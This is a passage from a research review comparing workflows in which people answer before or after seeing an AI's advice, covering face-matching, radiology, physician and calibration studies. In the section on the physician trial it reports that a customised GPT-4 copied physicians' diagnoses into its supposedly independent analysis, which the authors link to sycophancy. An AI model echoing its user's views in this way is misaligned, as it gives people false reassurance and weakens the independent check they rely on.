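On the 258 decisions in each condition where the AI was wrong, however, participants ended up with the wrong answer 38% of the time when they answered first and 28% of the time when they saw the AI's answer immediately. Kokje and colleagues attribute the higher error rate for answering first to the 66 cases in which the first answer was already wrong and matched the AI's, so nothing prompted the participant to reconsider. Answering first does better when the researchers exclude those cases.

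But leaving them out removes participants' own mistakes from only one side of the comparison. A fairer comparison starts with the first answers in these cases, 74% of which were right, close to the 72% participants got right when they could see the AI's wrong answer. Participants then gave up 31 right answers after learning that the AI disagreed. An alert that appears only when the two disagree may look like a correction, although the instructions warned participants that the AI could be the one that was wrong.

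In another experiment in the same paper, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so in only 27% of cases, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. When they asked for the answer, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that letting people choose when to see advice can reduce over-reliance simply because they see less advice.

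### Why the results differ

The effect of a forcing design depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Let a be the AI's accuracy, g the gain in the participants' accuracy when the AI is wrong, and l the loss when the AI is right. The overall change is then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × g − a × l

In the meal experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time. Forcing raised participants' accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, for a net gain of about 1 point (0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5). If participants had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 92.5% of the time, forcing would have lowered their accuracy by about 3 points. With an AI that was right half the time, it would have raised their accuracy by 7. These figures are only illustrations, because people adjust to the AI's accuracy, but they show why a design that works well with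 a poor AI can do harm with a good one.

The face-matching experiment also produced a small overall change, but for the opposite reason. Participants who answered first did about 9 points worse when the AI was wrong and nearly 2 points better when it was right. Because the AI was nearly always right, the gain slightly outweighed the loss. The two experiments' overall results are similar only because different gains and losses happened to offset each other.

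A first answer offers less protection when people and the AI tend to err on the same cases, so it also matters whether researchers plant the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues made their AI overlook an ingredient that had far more carbohydrates than anything else on the plate. People without AI found the right ingredient slightly more often on those meals (49%) than on the meals overall (42%), so their own judgement was worth protecting there. The mistakes in the face-matching experiment came from a real system and tended to fall on pairs that people also found hard. People's first answers were wrong in 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 11% of those where it was right.

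Incentives may have affected how much people gained from being interrupted. Mechanical Turk workers in the meal experiment earned $2.50, and only the top performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. The researchers excluded 49 of the original 260 workers for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. In the face-matching experiment, the top 10% of participants received a bonus.

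In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman asks whether forcing designs work mainly because they interrupt people who are not paying attention. She suspects the harder cases are those in which people reason carefully from mistaken beliefs. If she is right, an experiment with bored participants will overstate how much answering first helps people who are already careful.

Finally, most of these experiments included few AI errors. In the face-matching experiment, each participant saw only three wrong AI answers per condition, and all the evidence about wrong answers comes from nine pairs of faces. For the overall comparison, a simple calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a range from no benefit to about 2 percentage points in favour of answering first. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong more often, but the researchers divided the participants among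 more designs. "No significant difference" in either experiment therefore does not rule out effects that would matter to someone who makes thousands of decisions.

### Thinking after the AI's answer appears

Some designs show people the AI's output first and make them think about it before they accept it. The clearest success was in *Think Before You Accept*, where students had to justify their decisions about suggestions for their writing. The full comparison involved 129 students on a data science course. GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model, gave each student eight suggestions, four of which the researchers had told it to make flawed. For example, one recommended a theory with invented references, and another misinterpreted what the student's planned analysis could show.

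Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Students who also had to write a reason accepted 41% and 86%. The requirement made them more selective without making them more suspicious of the AI in general. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished sound suggestions from flawed ones, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Guo and colleagues did not find this improvement when people answered first in the rearrest experiment.

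The cause of the improvement is less clear. Many of the reasons students gave for accepting flawed suggestions were as brief as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Excluding students who accepted everything, those who had to justify their decisions typically spent about five minutes on them, compared with two minutes for the others. Writing a reason may have helped them think through their decisions or may just have slowed them down. Half the suggestions were flawed, an unusually high share, so students had more to gain from rejecting them than they would with a normal writing assistant.

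Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) obtained less convincing results with questions about an AI's plan. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts prepared in advance with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a control group answered no questions.

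People asked to identify assumptions missed the planted errors less often than those asked to consider what might change. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment does not show that either question worked better than none. People rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it had no measurable advantage. Together with the ratings from the meal experiment, this suggests that designers should not choose a forcing design by how much users like it.

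The accuracy results contradict each other. The group that identified assumptions was the most accurate in the raw figures, but in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, it had less than half the control group's odds of being accurate. The model also shows higher accuracy on tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw figures show lower accuracy. Both reversals would occur if the model had counted inaccurate answers as accurate, but a coding error is only one possible explanation. The accuracy results are therefore poor evidence for or against the questions.

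### What a judgement before the reveal adds

None of these experiments compares a first answer with a justification or a question on the same task. The results so far give no reason to think that a first answer improves accuracy more. The largest improvement in discrimination came from making people write reasons after they had seen the AI's suggestions. Both groups in that experiment had already written their own drafts, so it doesn't show how well justification works for people who haven't yet tried the task. Nearly half of the students had also used AI to some extent while drafting.

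Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's still lets researchers see what the AI changed, such as the 31 right answers that participants gave up in the face-matching experiment. Ghosh and colleagues asked people to rate each draft before and after the questions, but people had already seen the AI's work both times, so a change between the ratings measures only the effect of the questions.

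The two approaches may also catch different errors. A student who has written a proposal still has no opinion on whether a theory the AI mentions exists, so the draft is little help in spotting an invented reference. A request to justify accepting the suggestion gives the student a reason to check. A first draft may be more useful for catching omissions, because people who are asked about an AI's answer are likely to concentrate on what it contains. The breast-screening readers who missed cancers that the program had not marked could have justified every decision about its marks and still missed those cancers, because finding them required searching the rest of the image.

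## Accuracy among radiologists and physicians

Professionals have years of practice, so their first answers should be more accurate than those of people recruited online, and they may be less willing to change them. Two randomised experiments have compared the one-step and two-step workflows among professionals, one with veterinary radiologists and one with physicians. In both, participants who saw the AI's answer from the start scored slightly higher overall, but neither experiment was large enough to rule out chance.

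### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues selected 24 radiologists for the experiment at Mars. Nineteen finished, 11 in the one-step group and 8 in the two-step group, and median experience was nine years in both groups. Each made 1,320 judgements, covering the same 33 findings on the same 40 X-rays. Between 10 and 13 other radiologists had already labelled each image, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it. The researchers favoured images on which these radiologists had disagreed, to make the task harder.

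| | AI alone | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Absent findings marked present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Marked findings that were really present | 52% | 42% | 39% |

None of the differences between the two workflows in this table is statistically significant. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance here because only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have missed all 91 but still been right 93% of the time, more often than either group of radiologists. The radiologists missed slightly fewer findings than the AI, but their false alarms lowered their accuracy.

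The clearest sign that the order mattered comes from the red triangles, which appeared only for findings that the AI put at 60% or higher. A finding at 59% and one at 61% should be about equally visible on the X-ray, so a sudden rise at 60% in how often radiologists marked findings suggests that they were responding to the triangle. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points in the one-step group and 11 in the two-step group. The raw rates also rose more in the one-step group, from 20% of findings that the AI put between 55% and 59% to 48% of those between 60% and 65%. In the two-step group, they rose from 25% to 40%.

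The jump of 0.11 is puzzling because the two-step radiologists recorded their first answers before any triangle appeared and then changed very little. After the reveal, they added only 47 flagged findings, about 4% of those they judged. Much of their jump probably comes from the findings themselves, since those just above 60% may have been easier to see than those just below. If so, the 13-point difference between the two jumps is a better estimate of the effect of showing the triangles early than the full 24-point jump.

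Seeing the AI's flags from the start had little effect on whether radiologists marked critical findings, which the lead radiologist had judged to require immediate care for the animal. When the AI flagged a critical finding, one-step radiologists marked it 67% of the time and two-step radiologists 65%. For flagged findings that were not critical, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results, so the evidence is tentative and needs further testing.

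The eight two-step radiologists together changed 70 of their 10,560 judgements, 65 of them towards the AI's answer. This is an uptake of about 5%, compared with 44% in the face-matching experiment. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer, at least as measured against their colleagues' majority judgement.

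Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, as returning to any interrupted task does. The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output. The interface probably added to the effort, since for each image radiologists had to compare 33 percentages with the answers they had just given.

The experiment also shows what happened when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but only for findings on which radiologists usually agree. When the AI was right, one-step radiologists were right 96% of the time and two-step radiologists 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. This resembles the meal experiment, in which thinking first helped with the AI's mistakes and hurt otherwise. A gain of 4 points and a loss of 2 would cancel out if the AI were right two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, answering first would cost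 about 1.6 points:

0.06 × 4 − 0.94 × 2 ≈ −1.6

The 4-point gain is weak evidence. The standard error of the two-step figure is also 4 points, and among these clearer findings, the two groups marked the flagged ones almost equally often.

### What else changed in the Mars experiment

Answering first did not measurably slow the radiologists down. The two groups' median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds, and their averages were 189 and 191 seconds. Both differences were well within the margin of error. Individual averages ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six, so a study of 19 people could have detected only a very large effect on speed.

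When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group asked for a colleague's opinion 11% of the time and the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a sign that the one-step group thought more seriously about the AI's output. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so a few people may account for much of the difference. The experiment recorded the requests but did not supply the opinions, so the accuracy figures don't reflect what a colleague would have caught.

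Radiologists in the one-step group agreed with one another more than those in the two-step group did. Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for the one-step group and 0.49 for the two-step group, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 means everyone gives the same answers. Hospitals usually want radiologists to be consistent, but people who rely on the same AI will agree even where it is wrong.

Radiologists in the one-step group called the AI useful for 36% of the images, compared with 17% in the two-step group. The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and about 30 for the last five. When rating whether the AI made them faster on a seven-point scale, the one-step group gave it 4.2 and the two-step group 2.5, even though their measured times were similar. Consulting an AI can easily seem like extra work to people who have already made up their minds, especially if they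 then change fewer than 1% of their answers.

Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often the groups agreed with the AI. They also counted results as significant at the 10% level instead of the usual 5%. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that radiologists agree with the AI's flags more often when they see them early, but very little evidence on whether this makes them more or less accurate. The radiologists worked from a single image with no clinical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

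### Second readers and concurrent readers

Radiologists compared these workflows under other names long before the Mars experiment. They call a program a second reader when it is used in a two-step workflow, and a concurrent reader when its results are visible from the start. According to the European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), several studies of chest CT found that concurrent reading was faster and only minimally less accurate, though they often compared the two workflows on a single task.

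Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled seven studies of lung nodules, which are small spots on a chest CT that may be early cancers. Some studies used older detection software and others used deep learning. In studies that used the program as a second reader, sensitivity ranged from 21% to 73% without help and from 38% to 86% with it. In those that used it as a concurrent reader, sensitivity ranged from 64% to 72% without help and from 80% to 84% with it. We can't tell from these ranges which order is better, because the unaided figures differ so much that the tasks must have been very different.

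The pooled reading times are also inconclusive. Second-reader use added an average of 78 seconds per case and concurrent use saved 11, but neither change was significant. The 95% confidence interval for concurrent use ranges from 499 seconds saved to 476 seconds added.

Differences in method make the two kinds of study hard to compare. A second-reader study can get its unaided and aided results from one sitting, while a concurrent-reader study needs two separate readings of the same scan. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (2015) describes CT colonography experiments in which at least a month passed between readings so that the radiologists would not remember the cases. Part of the improvement in a second-reader study may come from looking at the scan twice. If radiologists only add marks at the second look, neither their sensitivity nor their number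 of false alarms can fall. Four of the five studies that reported false alarms per scan found more of them with the program.

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step workflow, despite the word "concurrent" in its title. Six readers scored scans from 100 patients without AI and then immediately scored them again with a commercial AI program. They changed 35 of their 600 scores, and residents made 19 of those changes. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of patients with and without significant cancer, rose from 0.86 to 0.87, a difference that chance could easily explain.

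In these few revisions, readers downgraded 15 scans they had first found suspicious, and five of those patients had significant cancer. They upgraded eight scans they had first thought unlikely to show cancer, and only one of those patients had it. On balance, the 23 changes lost four correct detections and avoided three false alarms. This fits the slight fall in sensitivity, from 89% to 87%, with specificity unchanged at 73%.

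An AI can also read the scan before the radiologist does. Many breast-screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) replaced the first reader with a commercial AI for half of the readings. Four radiologists, who could see the first reader's marks, made the final decisions. They were right 80.8% of the time after the AI and 85.0% after a human reader, mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms.

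The radiologists nevertheless corrected the AI more readily than they corrected colleagues. When the first opinion was equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Telling radiologists who the first reader was also raised the share of errors they corrected, from 13.6% to 19.1%. The difference between AI and colleagues may reflect healthy suspicion of the AI, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot, which the comparison did not account for. Radiologists rejected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

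### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

The low uptake at Mars could mean that radiologists stick to an answer they have just recorded, or that they discount AI no matter when they see it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. In the study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without predictions from CheXpert, a model published in 2019. Five chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

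Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's on average. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with an extension of Bayes' rule:

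log-odds(final) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log-odds(own estimate)

The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients who have the abnormality than among those who don't. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (b) and their own estimate (d). In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own estimate a weight of 0.88.

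Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI gives a prediction that is four times as common when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends at about 30%.

But the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction is based on a faint shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, it adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at 20% rather than rise to 30%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they had already seen on the X-ray. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from the one that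 would be right if the prediction were independent. AI assistance made the estimates worse in those cases.

Recording a first answer doesn't obviously help with this problem, because the radiologist still has to judge how much of the AI's evidence that answer already reflects. Showing which part of the image led to the AI's prediction might help more, though this experiment did not test that.

The experiment had three designs. In one, 159 radiologists read different patients' cases under each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases four times, at least two weeks apart, with and without AI. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' cases without AI and then read them again with it, which resembles a two-step workflow. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. However, they did not randomly assign radiologists to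 one-step and two-step workflows, so this evidence is weaker than a direct comparison.

The estimated weights come from the two designs in which the same radiologist read a case both with and without AI. About 70% of those pairs of readings were at least two weeks apart. Reluctance to change an answer they had just recorded is therefore unlikely to fully explain why radiologists gave the AI so little weight. A one-step workflow would not remove the problem, although the Mars experiment suggests it would reduce it.

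Individual results varied widely around these averages. About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI and the rest did not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), which examines a program for detecting blood clots in the lungs in actual patient care, also reports persistent differences in how radiologists used the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

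### Physicians and a customised GPT-4

An X-ray program typically gives a probability and perhaps a mark on the image, while a language model can explain its diagnosis and criticise the physician's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both workflows with 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. The trial used a version of GPT-4, since superseded, that was given detailed instructions for working with a physician.

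Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The 27 physicians in the one-step group gave the case to the AI at the start and could use its analysis throughout. The 43 in the two-step group first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It replied with its own analysis and a table comparing that analysis with the physician's, and physicians could then revise their answers. Two other physicians graded the answers out of 19 without knowing which group they came from.

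| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI (first answers of the two-step group) | 75% |
| Two-step, final answers | 82% |
| One-step | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%, next to the averages of 75%, 82% and 85%. The 90% matches the AI's median score of 89.5%. Its average, which is the right number to compare with the others, was 87% across 30 answers, five for each case. That average was not significantly different from the average of either group using the AI, so the experiment gives no sign that physicians and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

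Both groups scored significantly higher than physicians without AI. Some of the two-step group's 7-point gain may have come from taking a second look, because the trial had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. The 3-point difference between the two workflows was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 8 points against. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a 3-point one.

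The difference was larger for "clinically actionable" decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The one-step group scored 8.9 points higher on these, with a confidence interval from 1 to 16. These decisions account for 4 of the 19 marks, so this advantage adds about 2 points to the total score. The two groups scored about the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

An advantage on the decisions that affect patients most is a serious argument against making physicians answer first, but this result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it. It was one of several secondary comparisons, and the statistical test treated cases as independent even though each physician contributed several.

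Seeing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. After physicians in the two-step group saw it, their score on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. (These total 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) The score fell by one mark out of four in 11 of the 12 cases and by two in the other. The number of perfect scores rose from 61 to 88. The one-step group may have had as many cases in which the AI's analysis made answers worse, but nobody can count them because that group recorded no answers before seeing it.

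These physicians revised much more readily than the radiologists at Mars. Fourteen of the 43 never wrote anything to the AI beyond what the procedure required, yet all 14 changed some part of their answers. Their task left more room for partial changes, such as adding another piece of evidence or choosing a different test, and the AI gave reasons. The procedure also required them to choose whether to revise or keep their answers before moving on.

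About 95% of the physicians in each group also said they would use the system in their daily work, whereas the two-step radiologists at Mars were lukewarm about theirs. The extra step alone therefore doesn't make people dislike an AI, though physicians who volunteer for a trial like this are probably keener on AI than most.

Physicians in the one-step group took an average of 631 seconds per case and those in the two-step group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians, all in the two-step group, did not follow the procedure in every case. Without them, the two-step average rises to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the one-step average, and the difference becomes statistically significant.

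### When the AI sees the physician's answer

In this trial, the two-step physicians answered before seeing the AI's response, but their answers could still influence that response because they sent them in the same message as the case. The system's instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. However, a language model processes the whole message before it replies, so this instruction could not hide those answers from it.

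Everett and colleagues noticed the problem while reading the transcripts and checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group. They compared the AI's supposedly independent list of diagnoses with the first answers of two-step physicians. The list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen a physician's answers, and in 3% when it had seen only the case. For the next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

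The 48% and 3% represent 14 and 1 of 29 cases, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. However, the sample covered only two of the six patients, and GPT-4o judged whether two diagnoses matched. The researchers did not test whether the copying made the physicians' final answers worse.

Still, copying makes a second opinion less valuable. The AI listed five diagnoses, so if it repeats the physician's three, it can add only two. Copying also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a physician's diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, and an independent AI would list it 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Finding it on the AI's list should raise the physician's confidence to 80%. If letting the AI see the diagnosis raises those rates to 90% and 60%, the same agreement justifies only 60% confidence, and a physician who does not know that the AI copied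 will be too confident.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The copying may also help explain why physicians in the one-step group did better on the actionable decisions, because their views had not influenced the analysis they received. The trial cannot separate the effect of copying from the physicians' reluctance to change their minds.

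The problem did not arise at Mars, where the neural networks received only the X-ray. Software can also keep a language model's first answer independent of the physician's by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and then sending the physician's answer for comparison. Some of the physicians who departed from the procedure did part of this by accident when they pasted in the case without their answers.

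## Effects on confidence and calibration

People usually become more confident when an AI agrees with them, and some of that extra confidence is reasonable. A workflow can affect how confident people are on average, how well their confidence matches how often they are right (calibration), and whether they are more confident in right answers than wrong ones (discrimination). People need both calibration and discrimination to know when to defer to the AI.

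Researchers know much more about how AI advice affects confidence than about how answering first affects it. In most of the experiments that measured confidence, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to one-step or two-step workflows and then measured calibration, so they cannot show whether answering first improves it. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) comes close, because it concerns when learners get access to generative AI and measures how well they judge their own answers, but those answers are to a test they take without AI.

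### How much confidence agreement warrants

In the running example, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. They agree in 62 of 100 cases and are right in 56 of those, so an agreed answer is right about 90% of the time. They disagree in the other 38 cases, and the person is right in 14 of those, or 37%. Someone who starts out 70% sure should therefore become 90% sure when the AI agrees. When it disagrees, they should become only 37% sure of their first answer, so in a yes/no task they should switch to the AI's.

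If the person never switches, the increases and decreases in confidence should cancel out:

0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70

If people switch to an AI's answer whenever they disagree with it, and this raises their accuracy to 80%, their average confidence should rise to 80% too. For people who were well calibrated before seeing the advice, an increase in confidence is a mistake only when it exceeds the increase in accuracy.

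Shared errors make agreement less informative. Suppose the person and the AI are both wrong in 12 cases instead of 6, while each is right as often as before. They now agree in 74 cases and are right in 62 of them, so agreement warrants only 84% confidence. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, agreement was still strong evidence, but 2.3% of the first answers that matched the AI's were wrong, compared with about 1.1% if errors had been independent.

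Agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the person saw the AI's answer first, because the AI may have influenced theirs. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, someone who always copies it is also right in 80, and their agreement adds no information about which answers are correct.

Most people are somewhere in between, like the person in the running example, who accepts the AI's answer in 22 of the 38 disagreements. A two-step record separates this person's cases as follows.

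| | Cases | Right | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI | 62 | 56 | 90% |
| Disagreed, then switched | 22 | 16 | 73% |
| Disagreed, kept first answer | 16 | 8 | 50% |

If the same person reached the same final answers in a one-step workflow, the record would show 84 agreements, 72 of them (86%) right, but not which agreements warranted 90% confidence and which warranted 73%.

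### Confidence after the AI's answer appears

People's confidence often rises more than this arithmetic justifies. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged 40 claims before and after receiving AI advice worded in various styles. They were right 56% of the time before the advice and 72% after it. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. Those styles made their calibration worse, unless they had been underconfident at first.

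Being able to ask an AI can make people much more confident and less willing to admit they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, people declined to answer 17% of the time without AI and 1% of the time when they could get AI advice. Average confidence was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. The experiment compared having AI with not having it, so it did not test the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice. But it suggests that a two-step workflow should let people record "I don't know" as a first answer, because they will rarely say so once the AI's answer is available.

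Tsuchiya and Baba measured confidence before and after advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Average confidence rose in most groups, whatever the number of AIs, but the results differed greatly between unanimous and divided panels. The table shows average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, when participants predicted incomes.

| AI panel | Before advice | After advice |
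|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, unanimous | 3.90 | 4.41 |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 3.47 | 3.26 |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 4.16 | 4.59 |
| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 3.79 | 3.17 |

All of these changes except the one for the 4–1 split were statistically significant. The changes go in a sensible direction but don't match the strength of the evidence. If the AIs' errors were independent, only the margin between the two sides would matter. A one-vote majority would be right 70% of the time, as often as a single AI, whether the split was 2–1 or 3–2. A 4–1 majority would be right 93% of the time, as often as three unanimous AIs. Yet participants who predicted whether people would want a second date became more confident after advice from one AI (3.50 to 3.81) and less confident after a 2–1 split (3.58 to 3.36).

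However, all the AIs were decision trees built from the same 500 training cases, so their errors were probably not independent. That would make unanimity weaker evidence than the formula implies. A split may also have indicated a hard case, which would make some loss of confidence reasonable.

Participants were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AIs were unanimously wrong. When predicting incomes with three AIs, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time if all three AIs gave the same wrong answer, compared with 60% if only two did. This result concerns agreement among the AIs, so it doesn't measure the reassurance people get when an AI agrees with them.

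### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Recording people's confidence before they see the AI's answer keeps that answer from influencing their rating, but the AI's answers to earlier cases can still influence it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 cases, with an AI in the second round only. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80%. Participants always gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.

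In the second round, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer in the third round, after the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change significantly and averaged 64% without the AI's help. About three-quarters of the participants (201 of 270) were already overconfident in the second round but still less confident than the AI, so any increase towards the AI's level worsened their calibration. The shift was about as strong among people who only watched the AI decide as among those who could use its advice.

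The drift was weaker when participants were told after each case whether they had been right. With this feedback, their confidence in the third round was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Many workplaces can't provide such feedback quickly. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a faint spot was cancer.

The experiment had no group that worked through all three rounds without AI, so practice alone could also explain why participants' confidence moved towards the AI's. Most began less confident than the AI, and any confidence they gained from practice would have brought them closer to its level. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so, but people with unusually high ratings in one round tend to have more ordinary ones in the next anyway. The effect of feedback fits the researchers'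 explanation, but a control group would provide much stronger evidence.

Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 percentage points for first answers and only 3.0 for final answers. The closer match in final answers may have been reasonable, because 88% of them agreed with an AI that was right 80% of the time. The drift of first-answer confidence toward the AI's is more worrying, because designers may treat that rating as the person's independent view. Designers can check for drift by collecting some ratings before people start using the AI and comparing them with later ones.

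### Writing down an answer and the reasons for it

People are often overconfident even without AI. According to *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), answers that people call 90% certain are typically right only about 75% of the time. *Option fixation* (Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt, 2007) cites several experiments in which people were less overconfident when they had to choose an answer before stating a probability than when they only stated a probability.

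Sieck and colleagues suggest that people fix on the answer that feels more familiar and build an explanation for it, and that a separate question about confidence prompts them to consider the alternative. In their two experiments, people became less overconfident when they judged each possible answer separately. Neither method requires the person to answer before seeing an AI's answer, so someone in a one-step workflow could also choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it.

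Asking people for reasons improves their calibration only if they look for reasons they might be wrong. Koriat and colleagues gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. In the first experiment, people listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing one. They were better calibrated than when they answered similar questions without listing reasons.

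In the second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a contradicting reason improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason had no effect on confidence or accuracy, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing one of each improved calibration only slightly, which could be due to chance. Another 44 people wrote both reasons before choosing, and their calibration did not improve either, so the order seemed to make little difference.

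Writing reasons didn't inflate confidence in these experiments, although people were more confident when they rated their supporting reasons as strong. The strength of the contradicting reasons they listed was almost unrelated to their confidence. When a workflow asks for a rationale, as the one Huang and colleagues propose for accountants does, a request for supporting evidence may produce a useful record but is unlikely to correct overconfidence. Asking for the best reason to doubt the answer is more likely to correct it, though Sieck and colleagues note that later researchers have had trouble replicating the original result. People also find it harder to give reasons against an answer, and Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 people from the contradicting group because they wrote mostly supporting reasons.

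### Training people to judge their own answers

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better-calibrated people make better use of an AI. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the experiments with AI, they chose an answer and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The AI was right in 15 of the 20 cases.

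Ma and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. It sorts a person's answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose someone gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 60% and gets six right. Their ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The measure is noisy with only 20 answers, because even a perfectly calibrated person who gives five answers at 80% confidence will get exactly four right only 41% of the time, and any other result adds to the error.

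In the first experiment, with 94 people, those with a higher calibration error showed more over-reliance and more under-reliance. But Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right, so people who are bad at the task will tend to score badly on all three measures. Li and colleagues counted over-reliance only when someone gave up a right first answer, and in their experiment people with a higher calibration error showed slightly less of it.

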